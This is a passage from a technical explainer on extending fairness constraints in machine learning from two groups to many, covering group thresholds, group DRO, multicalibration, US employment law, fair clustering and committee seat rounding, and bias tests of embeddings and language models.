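This one model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, on every dataset. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while the method of Agarwal and colleagues took at least ten times as long as ordinary training. The other methods still had some value, because on three of the five census datasets the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method.

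Cruz and Hardt's main experiments used four racial groups: White, Black, Asian and "Other". They then repeated the census experiments with only White and Black people. On the task of predicting income, the equalized odds violation of the most accurate model, before any correction, was 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two. With two groups, the violation was below 0.1 on four of the five datasets, and below 0.01 on two of them. If 0.1 is acceptable, a fairness method could pass most of these tests without changing the model. Cruz and Hardt reached the same conclusion about the two easiest datasets and discourage using them with two groups.

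This is strong evidence for group thresholds on large tables of data. The income data alone had 1.6 million records, a fifth of which were available for setting thresholds. The evidence is much weaker for sparse groups, because the census experiments excluded everyone outside the four largest races. On the smallest dataset, a medical survey with three racial groups, the results were consistent with the others but much less certain. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, and they mention known artificial cases in which thresholds aren't optimal.

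### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy depends more on how many fairness constraints a method enforces than on the number of groups. When Jiang and Dobriban predicted income for five groups, a method that enforced only demographic parity reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.25 to 0.06, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.78. Their own method also limited gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and the share of positive predictions that were correct, and accuracy fell to 0.69. Even thresholds tuned on the test data did no better, so the loss comes mainly from the constraints. On COMPAS, with two groups, accuracy was 0.68 with no constraint, 0.67 with demographic parity and 0.61 with all four constraints. The datasets differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

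In Narla's census experiment, five groups had selection rates below four-fifths of the White rate. With separate thresholds under an equalized odds constraint, four of them rose above that level. The ratio to the White rate went from 0.61 to 1.00 for American Indian people, from 0.72 to 0.83 for Black people, and from 0.72 to 1.03 for Pacific Islanders. The test data included only 33 Pacific Islanders, so their figure is very uncertain.

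Some of the accuracy that seems to be lost to a fairness constraint can be lost because the classifier is optimised for a different measure. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), group thresholds reduced accuracy for the worst-off combination of attributes by 13.3 percentage points. But the thresholds were chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to suitable and unsuitable people, and by that measure the loss was only 3.2 points.

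Thresholds also have to keep the number of people flagged within what staff can handle. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six fairness adjustments on a system that identifies students who may need help. Before any adjustment, the system flagged 72% of students under 25 and 89% of those over 35, while advisers could deal with only 8% to 25% of students. Equalising the two rates at 80% would satisfy demographic parity, but the system would still flag far more students than advisers could help.

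*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that existing methods often help a disadvantaged group while significantly harming the advantaged one. It proposes changing only the disadvantaged group's predictions. This avoids levelling down, but it requires extra places, and with six races someone has to decide which groups count as disadvantaged.

### Training for the worst-off group

Minimax fairness aims to make the highest group error as low as possible, and it does not need a separate threshold for each group. A common training method for it is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed for neural networks. The algorithm measures the average error in each group, gives more weight to groups with high errors, updates the model and repeats.

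Group DRO accepts any number of groups, and the trained model doesn't need group labels to make predictions. But the method doesn't equalise selection rates, and it can reduce average accuracy. Small groups are a problem for this method too. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets, the smallest group had 56 training images. A large network can memorise that many, which reduces its training error for the group to almost zero. Group DRO then stops prioritising the group, even if the model does badly on new images from it. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed strong measures against memorisation to work well.

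The benefits of group DRO vary between tasks. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on two collections of face photographs. Accuracy for the worst-off group was slightly lower with group DRO on both collections, at 83.50% compared with 83.76% on one and 91.41% compared with 91.78% on the other.

### Multicalibration

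Another approach is to make the scores trustworthy for every group and leave the decisions to someone else. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people who score 0.6 turn out to be suitable. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups such as women, Hispanic people and Hispanic women.

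The algorithm searches for groups whose scores are wrong. If only 45% of the Hispanic women who score 0.6 are suitable, it lowers their scores to 0.45 and repeats the search until no large error remains. This can improve accuracy, since it only corrects mistakes. Its guarantees do not cover groups too small to check.

Multicalibration does not guarantee equal decisions across groups. When groups differ in their share of suitable people, a single threshold will usually select a larger share of one group than of another. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that, even when scores are calibrated, the people a single threshold selects from one group can be more likely to be suitable than those it selects from another. Suppose everyone selected from one group scored 0.9, while half of those selected from another scored 0.9 and half scored 0.6. Then 90%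 of the people selected from the first group would be suitable, but only 75% of those selected from the second.

A decision rule can equalise across groups both the share of suitable people among those selected and the share among those rejected. This requires the first share to be higher than the proportion of suitable people in every group, and the second to be lower. Adding groups can make this impossible. If 45% of one group is suitable and nobody in another scores above 0.42, no rule that selects some people and rejects others in each group can meet the requirement.

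### Looser tolerances for smaller groups

The employer could also keep demographic parity but let each group's selection rate differ from the overall rate by up to two standard errors. The limit would be 1.2 points for White applicants and about 13 points for Native American applicants. The model would no longer be adjusted to fit noise in the smallest group's rate. But any Native American selection rate between 16% and 41% would pass, including the current 20%, so the constraint would not require the employer to reduce the largest gap in the table.

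Weighting disparities by group size, as Kearns and colleagues do, has a similar effect to loosening the tolerance for small groups. Yang and colleagues say that this weighting improves the statistics for small groups "at the cost of some fairness". A looser tolerance is easiest to defend as a temporary measure, with a fixed date for tightening it as more data become available.

### When US law allows different thresholds

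An American employer can't lawfully use the six thresholds calculated above. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This also rules out separate thresholds for women and men, so an employer that enforces a gender constraint this way has a legal problem even with only two groups.

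Congress added the ban in 1991 because of a US Employment Service programme that converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. An employer that interviewed people above the 80th percentile therefore got the top fifth of each group, which is demographic parity achieved by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

The ban is still in force. The EEOC has proposed rescinding its hiring guidelines, but that would not affect the ban, which is part of the statute and can be repealed only by Congress. Under *Ames*, a White or male applicant who loses a place because other groups had a lower threshold faces the same burden of proof as any other plaintiff. Courts have said little about whether a machine-learning score counts as an employment-related test, but software that scores applicants to decide whom to interview looks very much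 like one. Even if such a score didn't count, Title VII's general ban on treating people differently by race or sex would still apply.

Title VII doesn't cover age. Since *Cline* allows employers to favour older workers, federal law would probably permit a lower threshold for applicants over 50, although some state laws might not. In lending, a lender can't use race, religion or sex in a credit score, but it can use age if the scoring system is statistically sound and doesn't count age against applicants aged 62 or over.

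Public bodies also have to follow the Constitution, and courts examine official classifications more or less strictly depending on the attribute:

| Attribute | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) struck down race-conscious university admissions |
| Religion | The same, when it prefers some denominations to others | *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin* (2025) rejected a state's test for a religious tax exemption |
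| Sex | It is substantially related to an important objective | *United States v. Virginia* (1996) ended male-only admission to a state military college |
| Age | It has a rational connection to a legitimate purpose | *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) upheld compulsory retirement for state police at 50 |

A public agency might therefore be able to justify separate thresholds by age but not by race, even if the formula and the disparity were identical.

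Using race only while developing a model is less clearly unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because of the racial pattern of the results. But the Court also said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer could argue that this covers comparing several models' results by race and then using the same model and threshold for everyone.

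Some methods don't use the protected attribute when making decisions. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) offers two, one that works during training and one that adjusts the finished model's probabilities. Zeng and colleagues derive the optimal rule of this kind for two groups. Its threshold for each person depends on how likely someone with their other characteristics is to belong to each group. An applicant whose college and address are typical of Black applicants would face a lower threshold than one whose details are typical of White applicants. The software never reads anyone's race, but a court could still conclude that the employer was using college and address as a substitute.

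## Keeping clusters and committees balanced across many groups

Some systems assign everyone a place, as when a school divides children into classes, rather than using a threshold to decide who gets an interview. These systems often use clustering, in which an algorithm sorts similar people into a chosen number of sets, called clusters. Suppose the employer clusters its 10,000 applicants by skills and gives each cluster its own recruiter. If most of the women end up with the busiest recruiter, the employer has a fairness problem even though it hasn't rejected anyone yet.

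Fair clustering sets a required mix of groups for every cluster, and cluster balance is how closely the actual mix matches it. Deleting sex or race from the data doesn't balance the clusters, because skills, addresses and incomes can still differ between groups. The algorithm therefore has to use the protected attribute.

### Pairing women with men

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, defined balance for two groups, which they call red and blue. For a cluster with R red and B blue members,

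balance = the smaller of R/B and B/R

A cluster of 40 women and 60 men has a balance of 40/60, or 0.67. Equal numbers give a balance of 1, and a cluster with only one group has a balance of 0. The balance of a whole clustering is the balance of its least balanced cluster, and it cannot exceed the balance of the population.

The method first divides people into fairlets, the smallest sets that have the required mix. With equal numbers of women and men, a fairlet is one woman and one man. The algorithm picks a maximum distance, checks whether it can pair everyone within that distance, and adjusts the distance until it finds the smallest one that works. It then runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on one member of each pair and puts the other member in the same cluster, so every cluster is balanced.

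Suppose three women score 10, 20 and 80 on a skills test, and three men score 12, 70 and 78. Ordinary clustering would put the three low scores in one cluster and the three high scores in another, so neither cluster would have equal numbers of women and men. The best pairing of women with men matches 10 with 12, 20 with 70, and 80 with 78. One balanced clustering puts the first pair in one cluster and the other two pairs in the second. The drawback is that the woman who scored 20 is now grouped with people who scored much higher.

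If the goal is to minimise the largest distance between any person and the centre of their cluster, pairing gives a distance at most three times that of the best balanced clustering.

### Caps and proportional shares

The definition of balance compares the numbers of people in two groups, and there are several ways to extend it to six groups. *Clustering without Over-Representation* (Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues, 2019) caps the share of any cluster that one group may make up. For women and men, this cap is equivalent to the original definition. If neither sex can exceed 60% of a cluster, each must make up at least 40%, so the balance is at least 40/60, or about 0.67.

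For race, a cap guarantees much less. The employer can't set it below 60%, because White applicants are 60% of the pool and at least one cluster must have that share or more. A 60% cap allows a cluster of 120 White and 80 Hispanic applicants, with no Black, Asian, Native American or multiracial applicants.

The alternative is proportional representation, which *Privacy preserving clustering with constraints* (Rösner and Schmidt, 2018) uses for any number of groups. Every cluster must have the same ratio between any two groups as the whole population. If the population is 60% White, 18% Hispanic, 13% Black and so on, every cluster must be too.

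A third extension, from *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026), keeps the idea of a smallest ratio. It calculates the ratio between every two groups in a cluster and takes the lowest. In the employer's pool, the lowest ratio is 50 Native American to 6,000 White applicants, or 1/120, and the strictest setting requires every cluster to reach it. A cluster of 120 White applicants and one from each other group meets this requirement, even though Black applicants make up less than 1% of that cluster, compared with 13% of the pool.

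| Cluster | Cap of 60% | Lowest ratio of 1/120 | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 White, 80 Hispanic | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 120 White, one from each other group | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 120 White, 36 Hispanic, 26 Black, 14 Asian, 3 of two or more races, 1 Native American | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, a cap of 50%, a minimum ratio of 1 and proportional shares all require equal numbers of women and men in each cluster. These rules can differ for race, so an employer has to choose between them, and software that reports "balance" may already have one built in. *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) offers a safer measure. It divides each group's share of the cluster by its share of the population, or the reverse if that gives a smaller result, and takes the lowest figure across all groups. The cluster with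 120 White applicants and one from each other group scores only 0.04, because Hispanic applicants make up 0.8% of the cluster but 18% of the population.

Caps are the right choice when the danger is that one group dominates. Ahmadian and colleagues wanted to cluster advertising keywords so that no advertiser could manipulate the auctions in any cluster, and an advertiser's absence from a cluster does no harm there. They also suggest using caps for committees. A cap can keep a White majority below a chosen share of seats, but it doesn't guarantee a small group a seat.

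### From pairs to sets of 200

Proportional shares turn fair clustering into a problem about common factors. To find the fairlet, the employer divides each group's size by the largest number that divides all of them. For women and men that number is 5,000, so a fairlet has two people. For race it is 50:

6,000 : 1,800 : 1,300 : 700 : 150 : 50 = 120 : 36 : 26 : 14 : 3 : 1

A racial fairlet therefore has 200 people. Every cluster must consist of whole fairlets, so the employer could form up to 5,000 clusters balanced by sex but only 50 balanced by race. The racially balanced clusters will also be less coherent, because it is much harder to find 200 similar people in exactly these proportions than to find a woman and a man with nearly the same skills.

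Even this depends on the employer's numbers being round. If one White applicant withdraws, 5,999 are left. Since 5,999 (7 × 857) has no factor in common with 50, the only exactly balanced set is the entire pool of 9,999 people. The employer therefore cannot split the pool into two or more exactly balanced clusters.

Even with only two groups, it can be impossible to divide a pool into smaller sets with exactly the same mix. If one man withdraws from a pool of 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the pool can no longer be divided this way, because 5,000 and 4,999 have no common factor. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with 999 red and 1,001 blue points.

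The chance of this rises with the number of groups. For large random counts, a prime number p divides one count with probability 1/p and all k of them with probability 1/pᵏ. The chance that no prime divides them all is the product

(1 − 1/2ᵏ) × (1 − 1/3ᵏ) × (1 − 1/5ᵏ) × …

over all primes. For two groups it is 61%, for three 83%, and for six 98%.

Avoiding this failure doesn't guarantee a useful number of clusters. To form ten, the employer needs group counts with a common factor of at least ten. Random counts have one about 6% of the time with two groups and about once in 400,000 with six. Exact balance is therefore easily lost with women and men too, but it is easy to restore when their numbers are nearly equal. For example, leaving out one woman from 5,000 women and 4,999 men allows 4,999 balanced pairs.

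An early algorithm by Chierichetti and colleagues for unequal groups handled only ratios of one to a whole number, so it could not handle a ratio such as nine to ten. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) mentions discarding part of the larger group at random as a workaround, but instead presents an algorithm that handles any ratio between two groups. It keeps everybody and runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the data.

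### Finding the nearest balanced clustering

An organisation often already has clusters, such as teams, and wants to balance them with as little disruption as possible. A natural measure of disruption is the number of pairs of people who were together and are now apart, or the reverse. Moving one person from a team of 100 to another team of 100 separates 99 pairs and creates 100 new ones, so it counts as 199 changes.

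*Towards Fair Representation* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for this problem when there are two groups of equal size. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people. If one group is larger, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, and few computer scientists expect one to be found. The paper's algorithms for unequal groups make at most 17 times the minimum number of changes when the ratio between the groups is one to a whole number, such as 1:3, and at most 33 times the minimum for other ratios.

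*Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to three or more groups. It shows that the problem is then NP-hard even when all the groups are the same size, so the only easy case is two equal groups.

Their proof uses 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. For example, an organisation might have 200 White, 200 Black and 200 Hispanic members. Six of its teams are entirely White and have 28, 30, 33, 34, 37 and 38 members. Two larger teams each have 100 Black and 100 Hispanic members. Every team must become one-third White, one-third Black and one-third Hispanic.

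The least disruptive solution keeps each White team together and adds equal numbers of Black and Hispanic people, all taken from the same large team. This works only if the organisation can divide the six numbers into two sets that each add up to 100. Here it can, because 30 + 33 + 37 and 28 + 34 + 38 both equal 100, and the solution takes 40,000 changes. The organisation could avoid having to divide the numbers by breaking every team into threes, with one person from each group, but that takes 43,271 changes. Trial and error is enough to find the right sets for six numbers, but with thousands there may be no practical way to do it.

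The puzzle would not matter if the organisation had only the White and Black members. Breaking all the teams into pairs would then take 13,371 changes, the same number as keeping the White teams together and finding the perfect fit. Leftover people from two equal groups can pair off one by one, and it makes no difference where each partner comes from. Where partners come from starts to matter with three groups, because the Black and Hispanic people who join a White team used to be colleagues and are worth keeping together.

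For many groups, Chakraborty and colleagues give algorithms that keep the number of changes within some factor of the minimum. With k groups of any sizes, that factor grows in proportion to k^3.81. For equal groups it grows roughly as k^1.6, with an extra logarithmic term unless k is a power of two. The exponents arise because the algorithms merge groups in rounds. With eight equal groups, the algorithm balances them in pairs, then in fours, then all together. Each round can roughly triple the factor, so log₂ k rounds give 3^(log₂ k), which is about k^1.6. For unequal groups, each round can multiply the factor by seven instead of three, and a preparatory step multiplies it by a further k.

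Going from two groups to six therefore multiplies the general bound by about 66, and splitting the six by sex multiplies it by another 14. These are worst-case guarantees, and real results could be far better. One advantage of the bound for race is that it doesn't depend on how unequal the groups are. Earlier guarantees for a related problem, fair correlation clustering, grew with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest groups. For this employer the ratio is 120, and its square is 14,400.

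### Allowing a range for each share

The usual repair is to give each group a range of allowed shares in place of an exact one. Bera and colleagues set an upper limit, to stop a group from dominating a cluster, and a lower limit, to protect minorities. In their experiments they derived both from one tolerance δ. A group with share s of the population must have between s(1 − δ) and s/(1 − δ) of every cluster. They chose δ = 0.2 to mirror the four-fifths rule. These are the resulting ranges for the employer:

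| Group | Share of applicants | Allowed share of a cluster | Allowed number in a cluster of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 48% to 75% | 48 to 75 |
| Hispanic | 18% | 14.4% to 22.5% | 15 to 22 |
| Black | 13% | 10.4% to 16.3% | 11 to 16 |
| Asian | 7% | 5.6% to 8.8% | 6 to 8 |
| Two or more races | 1.5% | 1.2% to 1.9% | None possible |
| Native American | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.6% | None possible |

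One White applicant's withdrawal no longer matters much. But a cluster of 100 would need between 0.4 and 0.6 of a Native American applicant, which is impossible. The smallest cluster that satisfies all six ranges has 160 people. Clusters of 251 to 319 are also impossible, because one Native American member is too few and two are too many. With the same tolerance for sex, every cluster size works except one and three.

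Ranges also don't allow more than 50 clusters, because each cluster still needs at least one Native American member. Mantuano and colleagues note that a dataset's own balance may be impossible to achieve with a given number of clusters, so their experiments use a nearby target that can always be met.

Most algorithms for this model first allow a person to be split between clusters, for example 40% in one and 60% in another, because this makes the problem much easier to solve. They then round the result so that each person belongs to a single cluster, which can break the limits slightly. For groups that don't overlap, the algorithm of Bera and colleagues misses a limit by at most three people. In their tests the miss was almost always smaller, and with no more than ten clusters, the clustering objective was at most 15% higher for fair clusters than for ordinary ones.

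The latest algorithm, from *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), reduces the violation of the limits to two people. It meets the limits exactly only while people are split between clusters. When the number of features is fixed, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres is at most about three times the minimum. Cheng, Mo and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below three unless P = NP, even when each person has only one feature.

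A two-person miss from rounding affects small groups much more than large ones, even though lower limits exist largely to protect small groups. In a cluster of 1,000, it widens the range for White applicants from 480–750 to 478–752, and the range for Native American applicants from 4–6 to 2–8. In a cluster of 200, it removes the lower limit for Native American applicants.

In *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings*, Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018) call a cluster essentially fair if the number of people from each group is the fractional solution's number rounded up or down. They acknowledge that an error of one person is large for a group with a tiny share. Suppose the employer forms 100 clusters of 100 people, and the fractional solution gives every group its exact share. Each cluster then has 60 White, 18 Hispanic, 13 Black and 7 Asian members. The remaining two places can go to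 two multiracial applicants, or to one multiracial and one Native American applicant. Since there are only 50 Native American applicants, half the clusters will have none, yet every cluster counts as essentially fair.

*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods become slow or numerically unstable when crossing several attributes produces many very small groups. Its remedy weights each group's disparity by the group's size, as Kearns and colleagues did for classifiers, so disparities in small groups again count for less. Suppose the employer sorted applicants into ten equal clusters and put all 50 Native American applicants in one of them. An even spread would put five in each cluster, so 45 are misplaced. The measure gives this the same weight as misplacing 45 of 6,000 White applicants.

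### Leaving people out

Arutyunova and colleagues keep exact proportions and instead leave some people out of every cluster. Their automatic rule takes the smallest group as the unit. It divides every other group's size by the size of the smallest group and rounds down to a whole number:

tₐ = ⌊size of group a / size of the smallest group⌋

A fairlet then has one member of the smallest group and tₐ members of each other group, and anyone left over belongs to no cluster. The algorithm builds the fairlets by matching each larger group separately to the members of the smallest group, then combining the matches. Each Native American applicant would be matched with 120 White applicants, 36 Hispanic applicants and so on. The largest distance between anyone included and the centre of their cluster is at most four times the minimum possible.

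For two nearly equal groups, this costs little. The rule would leave out two of the 1,001 blue points in their example. For the employer's six groups, the result can change dramatically when one person joins or withdraws. The ratios below list the groups in the same order as before, from White to Native American:

| Change in the pool | Fairlet | People left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 : 36 : 26 : 14 : 3 : 1 | 0 |
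| One White applicant fewer | 119 : 36 : 26 : 14 : 3 : 1 | 49 |
| One Native American applicant fewer | 122 : 36 : 26 : 14 : 3 : 1 | 101 |
| One Native American applicant more | 117 : 35 : 25 : 13 : 2 : 1 | 158 |

The rule never leaves out anyone from the smallest group, which is usually the group that loses most. The largest group doesn't bear most of the loss either, because every other group can lose up to one person fewer than the size of the smallest group. That loss is trivial for 6,000 White applicants but serious for a group only slightly larger than the smallest. If a 51st Native American applicant joins the pool, the 150 applicants of two or more races are no longer three times as many. The rule then rounds their number in each fairlet down to two, which leaves out 48 of them, almost a third.

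Within each group, the algorithm tends to leave out people who are far from everyone else, because including them would make the members of a cluster less similar. In tests by Arutyunova and colleagues, this gave tighter clusters than leaving people out at random. Tightness may be all that matters for market research. But if an employer uses the clusters to decide who gets a recruiter or a mentor, the people with the most unusual backgrounds would get nothing, and the employer would need another way to serve them.

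The employer can leave out fewer applicants by using larger fairlets. With 5,999 White applicants, it could build fairlets of 999 people, each with five Native American members, and leave out only nine White applicants. But it could then form at most ten clusters, and the guaranteed limit on cost would rise from four to 14 times the minimum. Arutyunova and colleagues also tested their rule on real data with five and six racial groups. Even after rounding, the fairlets were so large that fewer clusters were possible than with two groups.

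### A committee with ten seats

Suppose the employer sets up a ten-seat committee to represent its applicants. Women and men get five seats each. By race, the exact shares are 6, 1.8, 1.3, 0.7, 0.15 and 0.05 seats, and only the White share is a whole number. Letting each share vary by 20% doesn't solve this, because no whole number falls within the range for Black, Asian, multiracial or Native American applicants. The smallest committee that matches every racial share exactly has 200 seats.

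The employer therefore needs a rounding rule, and countries have long used such rules to allocate seats in parliaments. Here are three common ones:

- **Largest remainder** gives each group the whole part of its share, then gives the remaining seats to the groups with the largest fractions.
- **D'Hondt** divides every group's size by the same number and rounds down, choosing the number so that the seats add up to ten.
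- **Adams** does the same but rounds up, so every group gets at least one seat.

| Group | Exact share | Largest remainder | D'Hondt | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.00 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 1.80 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 1.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asian | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two or more races | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Native American | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the same applicants and the same aim of proportional representation, D'Hondt gives white applicants seven of the ten seats, while Adams gives them fewer than half. All three rules give women and men five seats each. With an odd number of seats, one sex would have an extra member, but both would still be represented.

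None of these rules is neutral. The Adams method gives Native American applicants 20 times their share of seats, which is hard to defend if the committee votes on how to divide a budget but easier if its job is to notice problems, since a group with no member can't report any. For a voting committee, the largest remainder method stays closest to the exact shares, but it leaves two groups without a seat every time.

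The employer can balance out the fractional seats across many committees, or across successive years of one committee. Twenty ten-seat committees have 200 seats, enough for 120 White members, 36 Hispanic members and so on, down to one Native American member. The shares are exactly proportional across all 20, but 19 have no Native American member. A lottery that gives each group its exact share on average has the same drawback, and an unlucky group could wait much longer than 20 committees for a seat.

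A committee may also consist of one representative from each cluster. In *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026) require both the clusters and their representatives to be balanced. They argue that balanced clusters lose much of their value if the representatives all come from one group and act in its interests. Balanced representatives also help less if the clusters are unbalanced, because members can come under pressure from the majority.

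Their algorithm misses the required mix within a cluster by at most two people. It takes the minimum and maximum number of representatives from each group as whole numbers, so the employer must decide how to round before running the software. If it enters six White representatives, two Hispanic, one Black and one Asian, it has in effect chosen the largest remainder method. In the United States, reserving seats by race could also be unlawful, for reasons similar to those that rule out separate thresholds.

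## Balancing groups in language and image models

Classifiers and clustering algorithms start from a table that records each person's group, but language models learn from text, where groups appear only as words, names and descriptions. Anyone who wants a language model to treat groups alike must therefore first decide which words stand for each group. This is easy for gender because English has matching pairs such as "he" and "she" or "mother" and "father", but it has no equally neat sets of words for six races or a dozen religions.

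### From one direction to several

Early methods worked on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar meanings are close together. The differences between vectors capture relationships, so the difference between "king" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "woman". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that an embedding trained on Google News also contained the analogy in their title.

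They took ten gender pairs, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each, and found that a single direction explained most of the variation among the ten differences. Call that direction g, with length 1. To neutralise a word such as "nurse", with vector w, they removed its gender component:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled the result to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

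One direction is enough for a pair because two points always lie on a line. "Church", "mosque" and "synagogue" normally form a triangle, so removing only the direction from "church" to "mosque" would make the word "violent" equally similar to those two but could leave it closer to "synagogue". Three groups need two directions, which together span a subspace, and k groups need up to k − 1, the same as the number of independent equations in demographic parity.

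Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their algorithm for sets of any size so that it could also handle race and religion, but they concentrated on gender. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, tried it with three races and three religions, using an embedding trained on 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. They subtracted each set's average vector from the words in it, pooled the results, and kept the few directions that explained most of the variation. Their bias score is the average distance between group words and words that should have nothing to do with them, where 1 means no association on average:

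| Attribute | Before | After full removal | After partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Every score moved towards 1, but an average over several groups can hide differences between them. If "violent" were at a distance of 0.8 from one religion and 1.2 from another, the score would still be a perfect 1.

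The method also left much of the bias in place. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that after gender debiasing, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected their old gender associations. Manzini and colleagues found the same for religion. They measured how strongly a profession's original association with "muslim" predicted the number of similarly biased words among its nearest neighbours. The correlation was 0.86 before debiasing, 0.77 after they removed one direction, 0.72 after two and 0.71 after three. Removing the second direction helped and removing the third hardly did, as one would expect with three religions, but most of the clustering remained.

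### Swapping one group for another

In counterfactual swapping, researchers change only the word for the group in a text and expect the model to respond the same way. They can train a model with these swaps, by adding a copy of "he grabbed the syringe" with "she" instead of "he" to the training data, or test one by comparing its answers to the two versions.

Suppose the employer wants to test its screening software for religious bias, and one applicant's CV contains the line "I play the organ at my church every Sunday". If "church" is replaced with "mosque", the line describes almost nobody, because the main weekly prayer at a mosque is on Friday and involves no organ. "Synagogue" has a similar problem, because the main service is on Saturday and Orthodox congregations don't play instruments on the Sabbath. If the software gives the altered CVs lower scores, it may be reacting to the strange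 claim rather than the applicant's religion. "I volunteer at my church" would be a better line to test, since all three versions are plausible. Tests for gender bias that replace "he" with "she" rarely require this care.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) reports that five debiasing methods, including swapping, worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender. On one test, four of the five methods reduced gender stereotyping in Google's BERT, but only two reduced racial stereotyping. On the same test, the pattern reversed in OpenAI's GPT-2, where three methods reduced gender stereotyping and four reduced racial stereotyping. The most reliable method used no word pairs. It prompted the model with a description of the bias, then lowered the probability of the words that the description encouraged.

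Poor word lists may explain part of the difference. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) also got weaker results for race and religion. It points out that the lists for these attributes are shorter than the gender list and contain more ambiguous words. "Black" and "white", for example, are also colours.

### Names as signals of race

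Many tests change an applicant's name instead of naming a group. First names usually signal sex clearly, but names signal race more clearly for some groups than for others. A surname such as Nguyen or Garcia is a strong clue, while many Black and Native American people have surnames such as Johnson that are also common among White people. Researchers therefore pick the most distinctive names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian women and men) and adds common surnames with strong racial associations. Such a test shows how a model treats people with distinctive names, who may be a minority of their group.

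Names also carry information other than race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses from small models that had to choose which of two first names fitted a sentence. Gender had the largest effect, followed by the age a name suggested, its popularity and its race, which the study measured only as how "white" the name was. Since popularity mattered more than race, a researcher who compares a popular White name with a rare Black one could mistake a preference for popular names for racial bias.

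The way a test signals a user's race can reverse its result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling that the user was Black or White through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some signals and White users with others. Across the study, changing the type of signal altered the answers more than changing the race did. An employer that tests its software only with names therefore learns little about how the software would treat an applicant whose CV mentions a Black student association.

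### Recent tests across several attributes

The most useful tests for someone extending a gender constraint measure several attributes in the same way. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) measured how much the responses of eleven models shifted with a person's religious appearance, gender or race. These are the average shifts for four of them:

| Model | Religion | Gender | Race |
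|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| UI-TARS | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

Religion had the largest effect in all four. Someone who tested UI-TARS only for gender would have found almost no shift, although its shift for religion was six times as large.

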